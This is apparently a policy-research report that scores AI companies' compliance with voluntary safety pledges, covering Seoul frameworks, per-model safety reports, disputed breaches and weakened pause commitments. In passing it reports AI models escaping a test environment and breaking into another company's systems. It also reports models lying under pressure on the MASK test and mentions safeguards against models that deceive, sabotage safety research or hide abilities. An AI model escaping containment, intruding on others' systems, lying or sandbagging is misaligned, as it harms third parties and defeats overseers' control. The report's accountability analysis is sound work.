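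Even the lower ends of these ranges are accurate only if the companies told the truth. If a claim proved false, its case would move from "met" to "broken" and both ends would fall. This is why the Brennan Center recommends that signatories of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits, with a board of outside experts supervising the auditors. Auditors could also examine security measures in confidence and publish only whether each one exists. Those findings would replace the range of 77 percentage points for the 48 cases on model weights with a single figure.

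## How many companies kept the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework?

Twelve of the 20 companies on the Seoul list (60 percent) have published a safety framework. Nine of them had a finished framework online when the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025.

Publishing a safety framework is the easiest voluntary AI safety promise to score, because if nobody outside a company can find its framework, the company has not published one. Scores for model weight security are much less certain when companies disclose nothing.

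In AGORA's copy of the text, the companies commit to publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. This wording still leaves it unclear whether a company that published on the second day of the two-day summit met the deadline. Someone also has to judge whether a document about, say, insecure code is focused on severe risks.

### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, scored the 16 original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Using 10 February as the deadline, it found that ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Anthropic got the highest letter grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

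ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites the tracker for a fuller breakdown: six companies fully met the commitments, four complied partially and six fell short. That agrees with the Midas Project's own total of ten failures. The rate depends on what the four partial cases are worth:

- Nothing: 6 ÷ 16 = 37.5 percent.
- Half a mark each: (6 + 2) ÷ 16 = 50 percent.
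- A full mark each: 10 ÷ 16 = 62.5 percent.

Meta and xAI had each published a document by 10 February, so the Midas Project must have failed them for the documents' contents. Mistral had published nothing. The 62.5 percent is probably the share of companies that published any framework, since ten of the 16 had done so by the end of the summit. The 37.5 percent would then be the share whose framework covered every component.

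*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes all 12 companies it covers, including Meta and xAI, as having fulfilled their Seoul commitments to publish. This doesn't contradict the tracker on the facts, because the paper counts documents while the tracker checks them against the text of the commitments.

The letter grades are a separate measure, and no company got better than a B-, including the six that passed on every component. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, although it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and deception by models. The tracker's author called the grades one opinionated take on the policies as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented, and asked readers not to take them too seriously. Another reader could reasonably move a company from a C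 to a D, but it would be much harder to dispute that Mistral had no framework.

### How the rate moves with the date and the list

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects and dates every public version of the twelve frameworks, so they can be recounted for any day. Of the 16 original signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had a framework when they signed on 21 May 2024. Google's AI division had published its framework four days earlier. Naver published one in June.

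*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) also counted four companies that September, but it included Magic, which had not yet signed, and left out Naver.

Six companies published frameworks within nine days around the deadline: Meta on 3 February 2025, G42 on the 6th, Microsoft on the 8th, Amazon on the 9th, xAI (a draft) on the 10th and Cohere on the 11th. In the more than eight months before that, Naver had been the only original signatory to publish a first framework. This timing is good evidence that the promise, or at least its deadline, changed what companies did, which the White House scores can't show.

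Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined the list on 7 February, adding four companies to the count. Magic had published its policy the previous July. Nvidia published on 17 February, ten days after joining and a week after the summit opened. Because the four joined only three days before the deadline, a scorer could fairly give them a few months. MiniMax and 01.ai would still have missed that later deadline, since they had published nothing well over a year after joining.

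| Closing date and rule | Original 16 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024, the day of signing | 3 (19%) | – |
| 30 September 2024 | 4 (25%) | – |
| 10 February 2025, finished frameworks only | 8 (50%) | 9 (45%) |
| 10 February 2025, with xAI's draft | 9 (56%) | 10 (50%) |
| 11 February 2025, with xAI's draft | 10 (62.5%) | 11 (55%) |
| 17 February 2025, with xAI's draft | 10 (62.5%) | 12 (60%) |
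| September 2026 | 10 (62.5%) | 12 (60%) |

The last two rows are the same because no other signatory caught up. METR (2025) counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, with xAI's marked as a draft. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported "at least 12" that November, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the 20 signatories as failing to honour the promise. In September 2026, Zhu still found only twelve developers with a framework. Some companies published a day or a week late, but the others that missed the deadline still had not published 19 months after it.

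xAI is the awkward case. It published a second draft on 20 February 2025 and a finished framework on 20 August, six months after the summit. A scorer who accepts drafts would call xAI punctual, and one who doesn't would call it late. Half a mark for lateness would be defensible, but then Cohere, a day late at most, would lose as much as xAI. Recording the delay in days beside the yes or no keeps more of the information.

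Of the twelve companies that have published frameworks, four (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Magic) already had them when they signed. Those four provide little evidence about whether a pledge makes companies start something new. Of the 16 companies that still had to produce a framework, eight have done so, or 50 percent.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum and American companies were more likely to publish. All six Forum members, which led the White House scores, had frameworks online by 9 February 2025. Six of the other 14 signatories (43 percent) have published one. Nine of the 11 American companies have done so, compared with three of the nine from elsewhere (Cohere, G42 and Naver). None of the three Chinese signatories had published by November 2025, and neither had Mistral, which is based in France, the summit's host.

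### Documents that might count

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published frameworks, lists six signatories that have published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. It counts IBM and Samsung neither as having published a framework nor as having failed to. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. Counting both as having kept the promise would raise the share of signatories that did from 60 to 70 percent. Leaving them out, as METR does, follows the Seoul wording more closely because that wording refers to severe risks.

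A scorer who applies that phrase strictly may also have to exclude Cohere. According to METR, Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. These are serious harms, but most other frameworks focus on catastrophes such as biological weapons. Without Cohere, the rate is 11 out of 20, or 55 percent. METR does not consider listing a framework an endorsement of its contents.

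In the newest borderline case, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework in November 2026 for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Under the framework, a developer should suspend or postpone the release of any model that crosses a red line, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Tse and colleagues argue that the thresholds should be lower than for a model that stays on its maker's servers, since users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

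That covers much of what the Seoul text asks for, but the framework recommends what developers in general should do and never commits Z.ai to doing it. It comes closest with an example from Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 model. Vetted security partners evaluated the model, and Z.ai then offered wider access through its own service before releasing the weights. The document also leaves out loss of control, citing a lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. On balance, Z.ai has published useful guidance but not a framework of its own. A scorer who disagrees would get 13 out of 20 companies, or 65 percent, with Z.ai 21 months late.

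Mistral may have a framework that the public can't see. It has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Zhu explains that signatories must maintain a safety and security framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. An unpublished framework could serve much the same purpose inside the company as a published one, but it would not keep a promise to publish.

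The eight companies would have a weak case if they objected that the commitments cover only frontier models and that they don't make any. They accepted the frontier label when they signed, and a company can write a framework before it needs one. Magic's policy, for example, has a trigger tied to a score of 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and METR has drafted an example framework for developers that have not reached the frontier. If four of the eight were right, the denominator would fall to 16 and the rate would rise to 75 percent.

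### What the twelve frameworks contain

METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025 and recorded which of nine common elements each one contains. METR drew these elements from the early policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so they match the Seoul text only roughly. The table pairs the elements with the closest parts of the promise.

| Part of the Seoul promise | Closest element in METR's comparison | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
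|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training | Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Explain how safeguards will keep risks below the thresholds | Deployment mitigations | 12 of 12 | None |
| Secure unreleased model weights | Model weight security | 11 of 12 | Naver |
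| Don't deploy a model if safeguards can't keep the risk down | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Don't develop such a model | Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Assign responsibility inside the company; explain any role for outsiders | Accountability | 12 of 12 | None |

The frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each contain all nine of METR's elements. These six are half of the published frameworks and come from 30 percent of the 20 signatories. The Midas Project also passed six companies, but Meta was not one of them. METR checked whether an element was present, while the Midas Project judged whether it was good enough.

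METR's count of nine companies with thresholds may be too low. METR looked for thresholds based on what a model can do, but the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. Nvidia sorts models by capability, intended use and autonomy, which a lenient scorer could accept. On the other hand, the count includes xAI, whose August 2025 framework outlines thresholds that the company "may utilize", wording that commits it to little because it leaves xAI free to ignore them.

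Eleven of the twelve frameworks, all but Cohere's, contain a condition for halting development or deployment. Only six contain conditions for halting both, and these are the same six that have all nine elements. Accepting Nvidia's, Naver's and Cohere's thresholds would therefore not make any of their frameworks complete.

A clause on halting deployment doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. It also found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, although METR had credited the earlier version of xAI's framework with conditions for halting deployment.

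Some frameworks also make their promises conditional. In February 2025, Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The Seoul text has no such exceptions. In a yes-or-no comparison, a conditional promise counts the same as an unconditional one, which is one reason the Midas Project's grades are much lower than you would expect from METR's counts.

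All twelve frameworks state an intention to set up internal and external oversight, which METR calls accountability. The Seoul promise requires a company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess its risks, judge whether its framework is adequate and check that it follows the framework. A company could keep this part of the promise by writing that it involves nobody, so a score of 12 out of 12 shows very little. The Future of Life Institute found that some updated frameworks still lack genuinely independent audits.

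METR has no separate element for **public transparency**. Besides general openness, the Seoul companies promised to publish updates with their reasons whenever their approach changes, which makes it clear when an update is due. Zhu found 19 revisions by seven companies. Six of the seven companies (86 percent) published some account of every revision, such as a changelog, a marked-up copy or a blog post. xAI published none for any of its four, so 15 of the 19 revisions (79 percent) had an account. Both percentages are generous, since an account can leave out changes or give no reasons.

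A framework can include every element and still be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Even a company that combined the best practices from all of them would score only 51 percent. That is still almost three times the median, so the companies could do far better by copying one another.

METR's comparison is also partly out of date, because six of the twelve companies have issued new versions of their frameworks since December 2025. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute found the largest developers have weakened key commitments.

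### Published, complete or followed?

The Future of Life Institute's index separates publication from implementation. Seven of the nine companies it covers signed the Seoul commitments. Five of those seven (71 percent) had published a framework when the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026; Z.ai and Mistral had not. The institute describes Anthropic and Meta (29 percent of the seven) as having substantially implemented their frameworks, and lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress.

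These labels are weak evidence of how companies behave. The institute attributes Anthropic's label to the company's own survey answer, and xAI did not answer the survey. "Substantially implemented" means only that most of the framework's policies, processes and safeguards are in operation, so a company could reach that stage and then skip a required test before its next release.

Publishing a safety framework can, by itself, make little difference to a company's framework grade in the index. xAI, which had a framework, got a D, while Z.ai, which had none, got a D-. The institute attributes Z.ai's grade largely to the rules Chinese companies must follow. Both were well behind Anthropic, which got a B-, the same grade the Midas Project had given it 17 months earlier.

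Anyone quoting a single rate for the Seoul promise should therefore say what it measures. Of the 20 signatories, 60 percent have published a framework and 30 percent have one that contained all of METR's elements in December 2025. No comparable figure exists for the share that follow their frameworks, because nobody has listed every time each framework required a company to act.

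## Can lists of broken promises be turned into rates?

A breach list can supply the broken cases for a rate, but not the denominator. To get the denominator, someone has to find every other occasion when the same promise fell due, including those nobody complained about. This is slow, but it is feasible for promises with public results, such as a report on each new model.

### What the lists record

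The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard tracks both changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. So some entries concern promises that a company rewrote, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and a scorer can't simply count those as broken.

ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* covers even more. It compares what AI companies and their leaders say with what they do, and includes inconsistent statements and changes of position as well as broken promises. Three of the four entries for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compare a statement about risk or regulation with the company's lobbying. Wanting governments to create testing regimes and then lobbying against one that California proposed may be inconsistent, but it doesn't break a promise. The fourth entry is closer to a broken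 promise, because it compares a statement that Anthropic would not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities with the launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company said raised the industry bar for intelligence.

The entries also overlap. Three of the five entries for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, start from the same remark that AI going badly could mean "lights out for all of us", and two of those three are identical. A scorer who counted entries would count that remark three times.

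AI Lab Watch's page of commitments lists promises instead of breaches, so it is the closest available source for the denominator of a rate. But it hasn't been maintained since September 2025, so it lacks the past year's promises. It also lists each promise only once, although a promise to report on every new model comes due with each release.

### Why some companies collect more entries

Kept promises rarely make the news. In August 2025, xAI set a limit on how often its models may lie in a test, and a week later it released a model that exceeded the limit. The Information reported this after AI Lab Watch pointed it out. xAI's Grok 4.1 stayed under the limit that November, but its score was also a decline in honesty, and The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* covered it as one. Gallagher mentions the score only as a narrow pass.

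Well-known companies also get more scrutiny. The Midas Project has a separate collection of documents on OpenAI's governance and leadership, and more than 10,000 people signed an open letter asking OpenAI about its restructuring. Gallagher's examples all come from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Companies that never published a safety framework, such as Mistral AI and MiniMax, have no framework rules to break.

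Breaches of specific promises are easier to detect, as three statements in xAI's Risk Management Framework (2025) show. xAI made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a public test and on models answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also declared its security good enough to stop a motivated thief without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. AI Lab Watch's post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025) discusses all three. There was a documented breach of the dishonesty limit within a week, because xAI published the score. xAI did not say whether the same model met the limit on restricted questions. The post calls the security claim implausible, but no outsider can show that it is false. Of the three, only the dishonesty limit can be listed with confidence as broken.

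xAI could have avoided that entry by setting no limit or by keeping the score to itself. A grid of companies and safety practices would be fairer than a list of failures if each cell showed whether the company never promised the practice, promised it, or actually follows it. A broken promise would then no longer look worse than no promise at all.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has promised not to release a High model without safeguards, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had added safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities. OpenAI acknowledged in the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached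 the High level.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out a further set of safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes these as protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The accusation mattered legally because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

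OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards apply only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company's internal experts and indirect tests had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

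Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, found nothing ambiguous in the documents. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, and pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report released with the model, on the day the promise fell due. This timing weakens OpenAI's defence but does not show what the original wording meant, so "disputed" is the fairest mark.

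A scorer who accepts OpenAI's reading of the promise should mark GPT-5.3-Codex "not applicable" rather than "kept", because under that reading the promise did not apply to it.

The dispute returned in July 2026, when OpenAI admitted that models of its own had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just come out, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the models had apparently worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that long-range autonomy was plain. His question concerns new occasions when the same promise may have applied, and it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy in February.

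The incident may also have triggered a second promise. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a model that reaches "Critical", the level above High, until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought the models had reached Critical on a plain reading of the definition, but he noted that it requires exploits "of all severity levels", which the break-in may not have demonstrated. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions on this and promised a technical report after its review. Until someone settles whether a model was Critical, a scorer can't tell whether to include the promise to halt in the denominator.

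### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the duty to re-evaluate

Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for harder reasoning, on 12 February 2026. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning, more than two and a half times Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1 percent. Some of the gap may come from the extra reasoning the mode allows. Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and Gallagher's account suggests this update did.

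When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that its additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. On 19 February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card, a short report on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model for a week. The timing makes this plausible, but it contradicts what the spokesperson said.

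The two replies lead to different marks. If the first is right, the update did not trigger the duty, so the case should be marked "not applicable". If the second is right, Google kept its promise by carrying out the evaluations, because the quoted sentence does not require it to publish them. No outsider has seen those evaluations, so "undocumented" is more accurate than "broken". The same launch can get a different mark under Google's promise to report publicly on significant new models, where the lack of a separate report counts against it.

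A scorer also has to use the version of the framework that was in force at the time. Google DeepMind lists version 3.0, from September 2025, and version 3.1, from 17 April 2026. Version 3.0 was in force when Google updated Deep Think.

### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50 percent limit

xAI's limit relies on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A tester also puts the question to the model without the role. If the model contradicts its neutral answer while playing the role, it has lied. xAI allows deployment only if the dishonesty rate is below 50 percent.

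The framework is dated 20 August 2025. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days later, gives a rate of 71.9 percent. xAI said the result was not a serious concern because the model was for coding and it did not expect wide use as a general assistant, and added that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. But it also acknowledged that people could use the model for general-purpose chat.

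AI Lab Watch objected that the limit has no exception for capability or use. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* appeared on AI Lab Watch's own blog a week after it was first published, and xAI had not replied by then. xAI (2025) kept the limit in the 30 December edition, again without an exception for coding models.

This is the clearest breach of the three, because xAI published both the limit and the score that exceeded it. In its explanation, xAI addressed whether the breach was dangerous, not whether it happened. Its best defence, which it did not use, is the framework's loose phrase "may utilize". If that phrase excuses the release, the limit was never a commitment, and a later model that meets it can't be counted as a kept commitment.

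Whether the breach mattered for safety is a separate question. AI Lab Watch considers MASK nearly irrelevant to the risk of losing control of an AI system. A company could keep this promise with a model that lies in 49 percent of the test's cases, and AI Lab Watch thinks the 50 percent limit would be far too high even if the test were relevant.

The next two releases show why a denominator is useful. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports dishonesty rates for Grok 4 Fast, and The Decoder reports them for Grok 4.1.

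| Release after the limit took effect | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | – |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 | 49% | 46% |

If only the results with reasoning count, xAI kept its promise for two of three releases. If every mode has to pass, it kept it for one of three. If each mode counts separately, it kept it in three of five cases. The search for kept cases also turned up another apparent breach, for Grok 4 Fast without reasoning, which Gallagher doesn't mention.

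Later models are harder to add to the count. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports results on a modified version of MASK, so a scorer first has to decide whether a result on that version can satisfy a limit set on the old one.

### What a disputed case does to the rate

The table groups each disputed case with comparable occasions. For OpenAI, these are four models for which the company reports safeguards matched to a High rating in biology: GPT-5, GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex system card* covers the first two, and its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* covers the third. For Google, they are Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which have published safety documents. For xAI, they are the two later releases, scored with reasoning. The table counts all the undisputed cases as kept, partly based on the companies' own reports.

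| Disputed case | Other occasions | Coded broken | Left out | Coded kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity safeguards | None | 0 of 1 (0%) | No rate | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| The same case, with the biology ratings | 4 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 2 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 2 | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |

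As with undocumented cases, leaving out a disputed case gives the companies the same 100 percent as deciding it in their favour. A scorer should therefore report the range, such as 67 to 100 percent, and the number of disputed cases. These sets are far too small to describe a company's general conduct, but they show how much the rate depends on one decision, which the length of a breach list can't show.

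### Safety reports, release by release

The promise to publish a report on each significant new model can be counted once for each model. That covers several models per company, whereas Wang and colleagues scored one flagship model from each. But this count shows only whether and when each model got a report, not what the report contains.

Google and OpenAI made this promise to the White House. xAI did not, but at Seoul it agreed to disclose its models' capabilities and inappropriate uses and to be transparent about risk assessments. Fortune (2025) noted this when xAI released Grok 4 without a report. The White House text sets no deadline, so "on time" here means by the day of the public launch, when users first need the information.

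A full list for 2025 and 2026 would need launch and report dates for every preview, small version and specialised model. The 11 releases below are a complete list for only three product lines: Google's numbered Pro models from March 2025 to February 2026, xAI's Grok language models from July to 17 November 2025, and OpenAI's most advanced Codex model in each version from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3. Variants of one model count as one release. The set can't be used to rank the companies because the periods differ.

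| Release | Evidence of a report | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None by 9 April 2025 | Late at best |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Safety framework report, November 2025 | Timing unsettled |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Model card with the release, February 2026 | On time |
| Grok 4 | Launched July 2025; card dated 20 August | Late |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Card dated 26 August 2025; announced 28 August | On time |
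| Grok 4 Fast | Card dated 19 September 2025 | Timing unsettled |
| Grok 4.1 | Card with the release, November 2025 | On time |
| GPT-5-Codex | Report published | Timing unsettled |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Report published | Timing unsettled |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Addendum to the GPT-5.2 report | Timing unsettled |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Report with the release, February 2026 | On time |

On 2 April 2025, Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but no report had appeared a week later. For the other Google models, the evidence is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and Constellation Research's *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), which confirms the launch date. TechDevNotes' *Grok Code Fast 1* reproduces xAI's announcement of 28 August.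 The remaining cards are xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*.

Four reports were on time, two were not, and the timing of the other five is unsettled. The on-time rate is between 4 out of 11 (36 percent) and 9 out of 11 (82 percent). The true figure is probably near the top of that range, because the five documents present their models as new and nobody in these sources complains that they were late. The companies published a report, on time or late, for at least 10 of the 11 models (91 percent).

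Of the six releases with settled timing, four (67 percent) had reports that were on time. If those six were a random sample of releases, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 30 to 90 percent. But journalists are more likely to write about a missing report than one published on time, so the sample is not random and the interval probably understates the uncertainty.

The date printed on a report is weaker evidence than it looks. AI Lab Watch found that xAI removed a reference to testing by the UK AI Security Institute from the Grok 4 card on 21 or 22 August 2025 but left the card dated 20 August. xAI's later *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August, improves on this with a changelog, which shows that the company corrected several results five days later, including the one for MASK. A report published on time can still contain wrong figures, which this tally wouldn't detect.

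The two known failures are the two earliest releases in the set. None of the nine later releases is known to have had a late report. This suggests that Google and xAI became more punctual after the summer of 2025, but the numbers are too small to show why.

### Which models are "significant"?

The promise covers only significant releases, and a scorer can draw that line in several places.

| Which releases count as significant | Releases | Lowest on-time rate | Highest on-time rate |
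|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 in the three product lines | 11 | 36% | 82% |
| General-purpose models that replaced the company's previous best | 5 | 40% | 60% |
| Those five and GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| All 11 and three others known for late or missing reports | 14 | 29% | 64% |

The second row follows the September 2023 White House wording. It keeps the three Gemini models, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, and drops the cheaper Grok models and the coding models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A definition of "significant" that excludes such a model is poorly suited to a safety promise, and the third row adds it back.

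The last row adds OpenAI's Deep Research, whose report came weeks late according to Fortune; GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a technical safety report according to the web page *Lab Behavior & Industry*; and the February 2026 update to Deep Think. Adding them lowers the highest possible rate from 82 to 64 percent. That drop is misleading. The sources mention these three releases because someone noticed that a report was missing or late, while comparable products and minor models that launched with a report got no such attention and are not in the row. A scorer who wants a broader definition has to add every release that fits it. Otherwise, releases with missing or late reports will be over-represented in the denominator, as they are in a list of breaches.

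The rate also depends on what kind of document counts. OpenAI's reports on GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex build on earlier reports about GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. If each model needed a self-contained report, the highest rate for the 11 releases would fall to 7 out of 11, or 64 percent. That requirement seems too strict for a variant of a model that already has a full report, as long as the company tested what had changed.

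Extending the count through 2026 would add several more xAI models. Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6 have cards. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* also lists Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7, and a scorer would have to look for their reports. This would be much easier on launch day, when anyone could save a copy of the company's safety page to show whether the report was there. For five of the 11 releases, that is unknown.

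## How should rewritten, withdrawn or untested promises be counted?

A kept-or-broken count has no category for a promise that a company rewrote before it fell due, one that ended, or a conditional one whose condition was never met. Counting these promises as kept gives companies credit for promises they never had to honour, while counting them as broken treats a company that openly changes its policy the same as one that ignores it. The hardest case is the promise to pause AI development when safeguards fall short, because a company that keeps it could lose its place among the leaders.

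### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) based the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for models that pose a given degree of danger. It committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it became able to build them before it could follow the safety procedures for their level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic called the commitment to pause or delay perhaps the policy's most notable aspect in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement it wrote for the British government.

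The 2023 version had one narrow exception. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Competitors' ordinary conduct did not qualify, and a footnote ruled out giving a model a lower safety level merely because other companies' models posed the same danger.

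Later versions had a broader exception. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still promised to pause training if it lacked the required security, but it reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that the commitment had therefore always been conditional. They add that many people still took it as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

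Anthropic also changed some smaller promises shortly before they came due. In 2023 it had committed to define the fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. It dropped that commitment on 31 March 2025 and activated its third-level safeguards in May. On 14 May it narrowed the third-level security standard to exclude theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal the weights and that the main danger at this level came from many users getting around a model's safeguards. That may be right, but a scorer who read only the newest version of the policy would not notice that the standard had become easier to meet.

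### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Regardless of competitors, Anthropic promises to maintain its third-level protections and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

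The unconditional promise to pause is gone. Anthropic now commits to delay development or release in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of recent AI progress into one:

- Anthropic has a clear lead, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay ends if it no longer believes it has that lead.
- All competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs.

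Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial had not settled how dangerous they were. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels alone, since the research organisation RAND considers the strictest security standard "currently not possible".

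Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. It deserves some credit for not doing so, since a weak definition would have protected its record in a kept-or-broken count and the open withdrawal attracted criticism.

In version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Every company has that freedom, so a scorer shouldn't count the clarification as a commitment.

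### Did four companies weaken the promise?

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. Its reviewers complained of shifting standards. Axios points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. That is a good reason to check the finding against the companies' policies.

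The policy texts confirm the claim for Anthropic. For OpenAI, they support "weakened" but not "voided". In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI still promises to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level. The weakening comes from a separate provision under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

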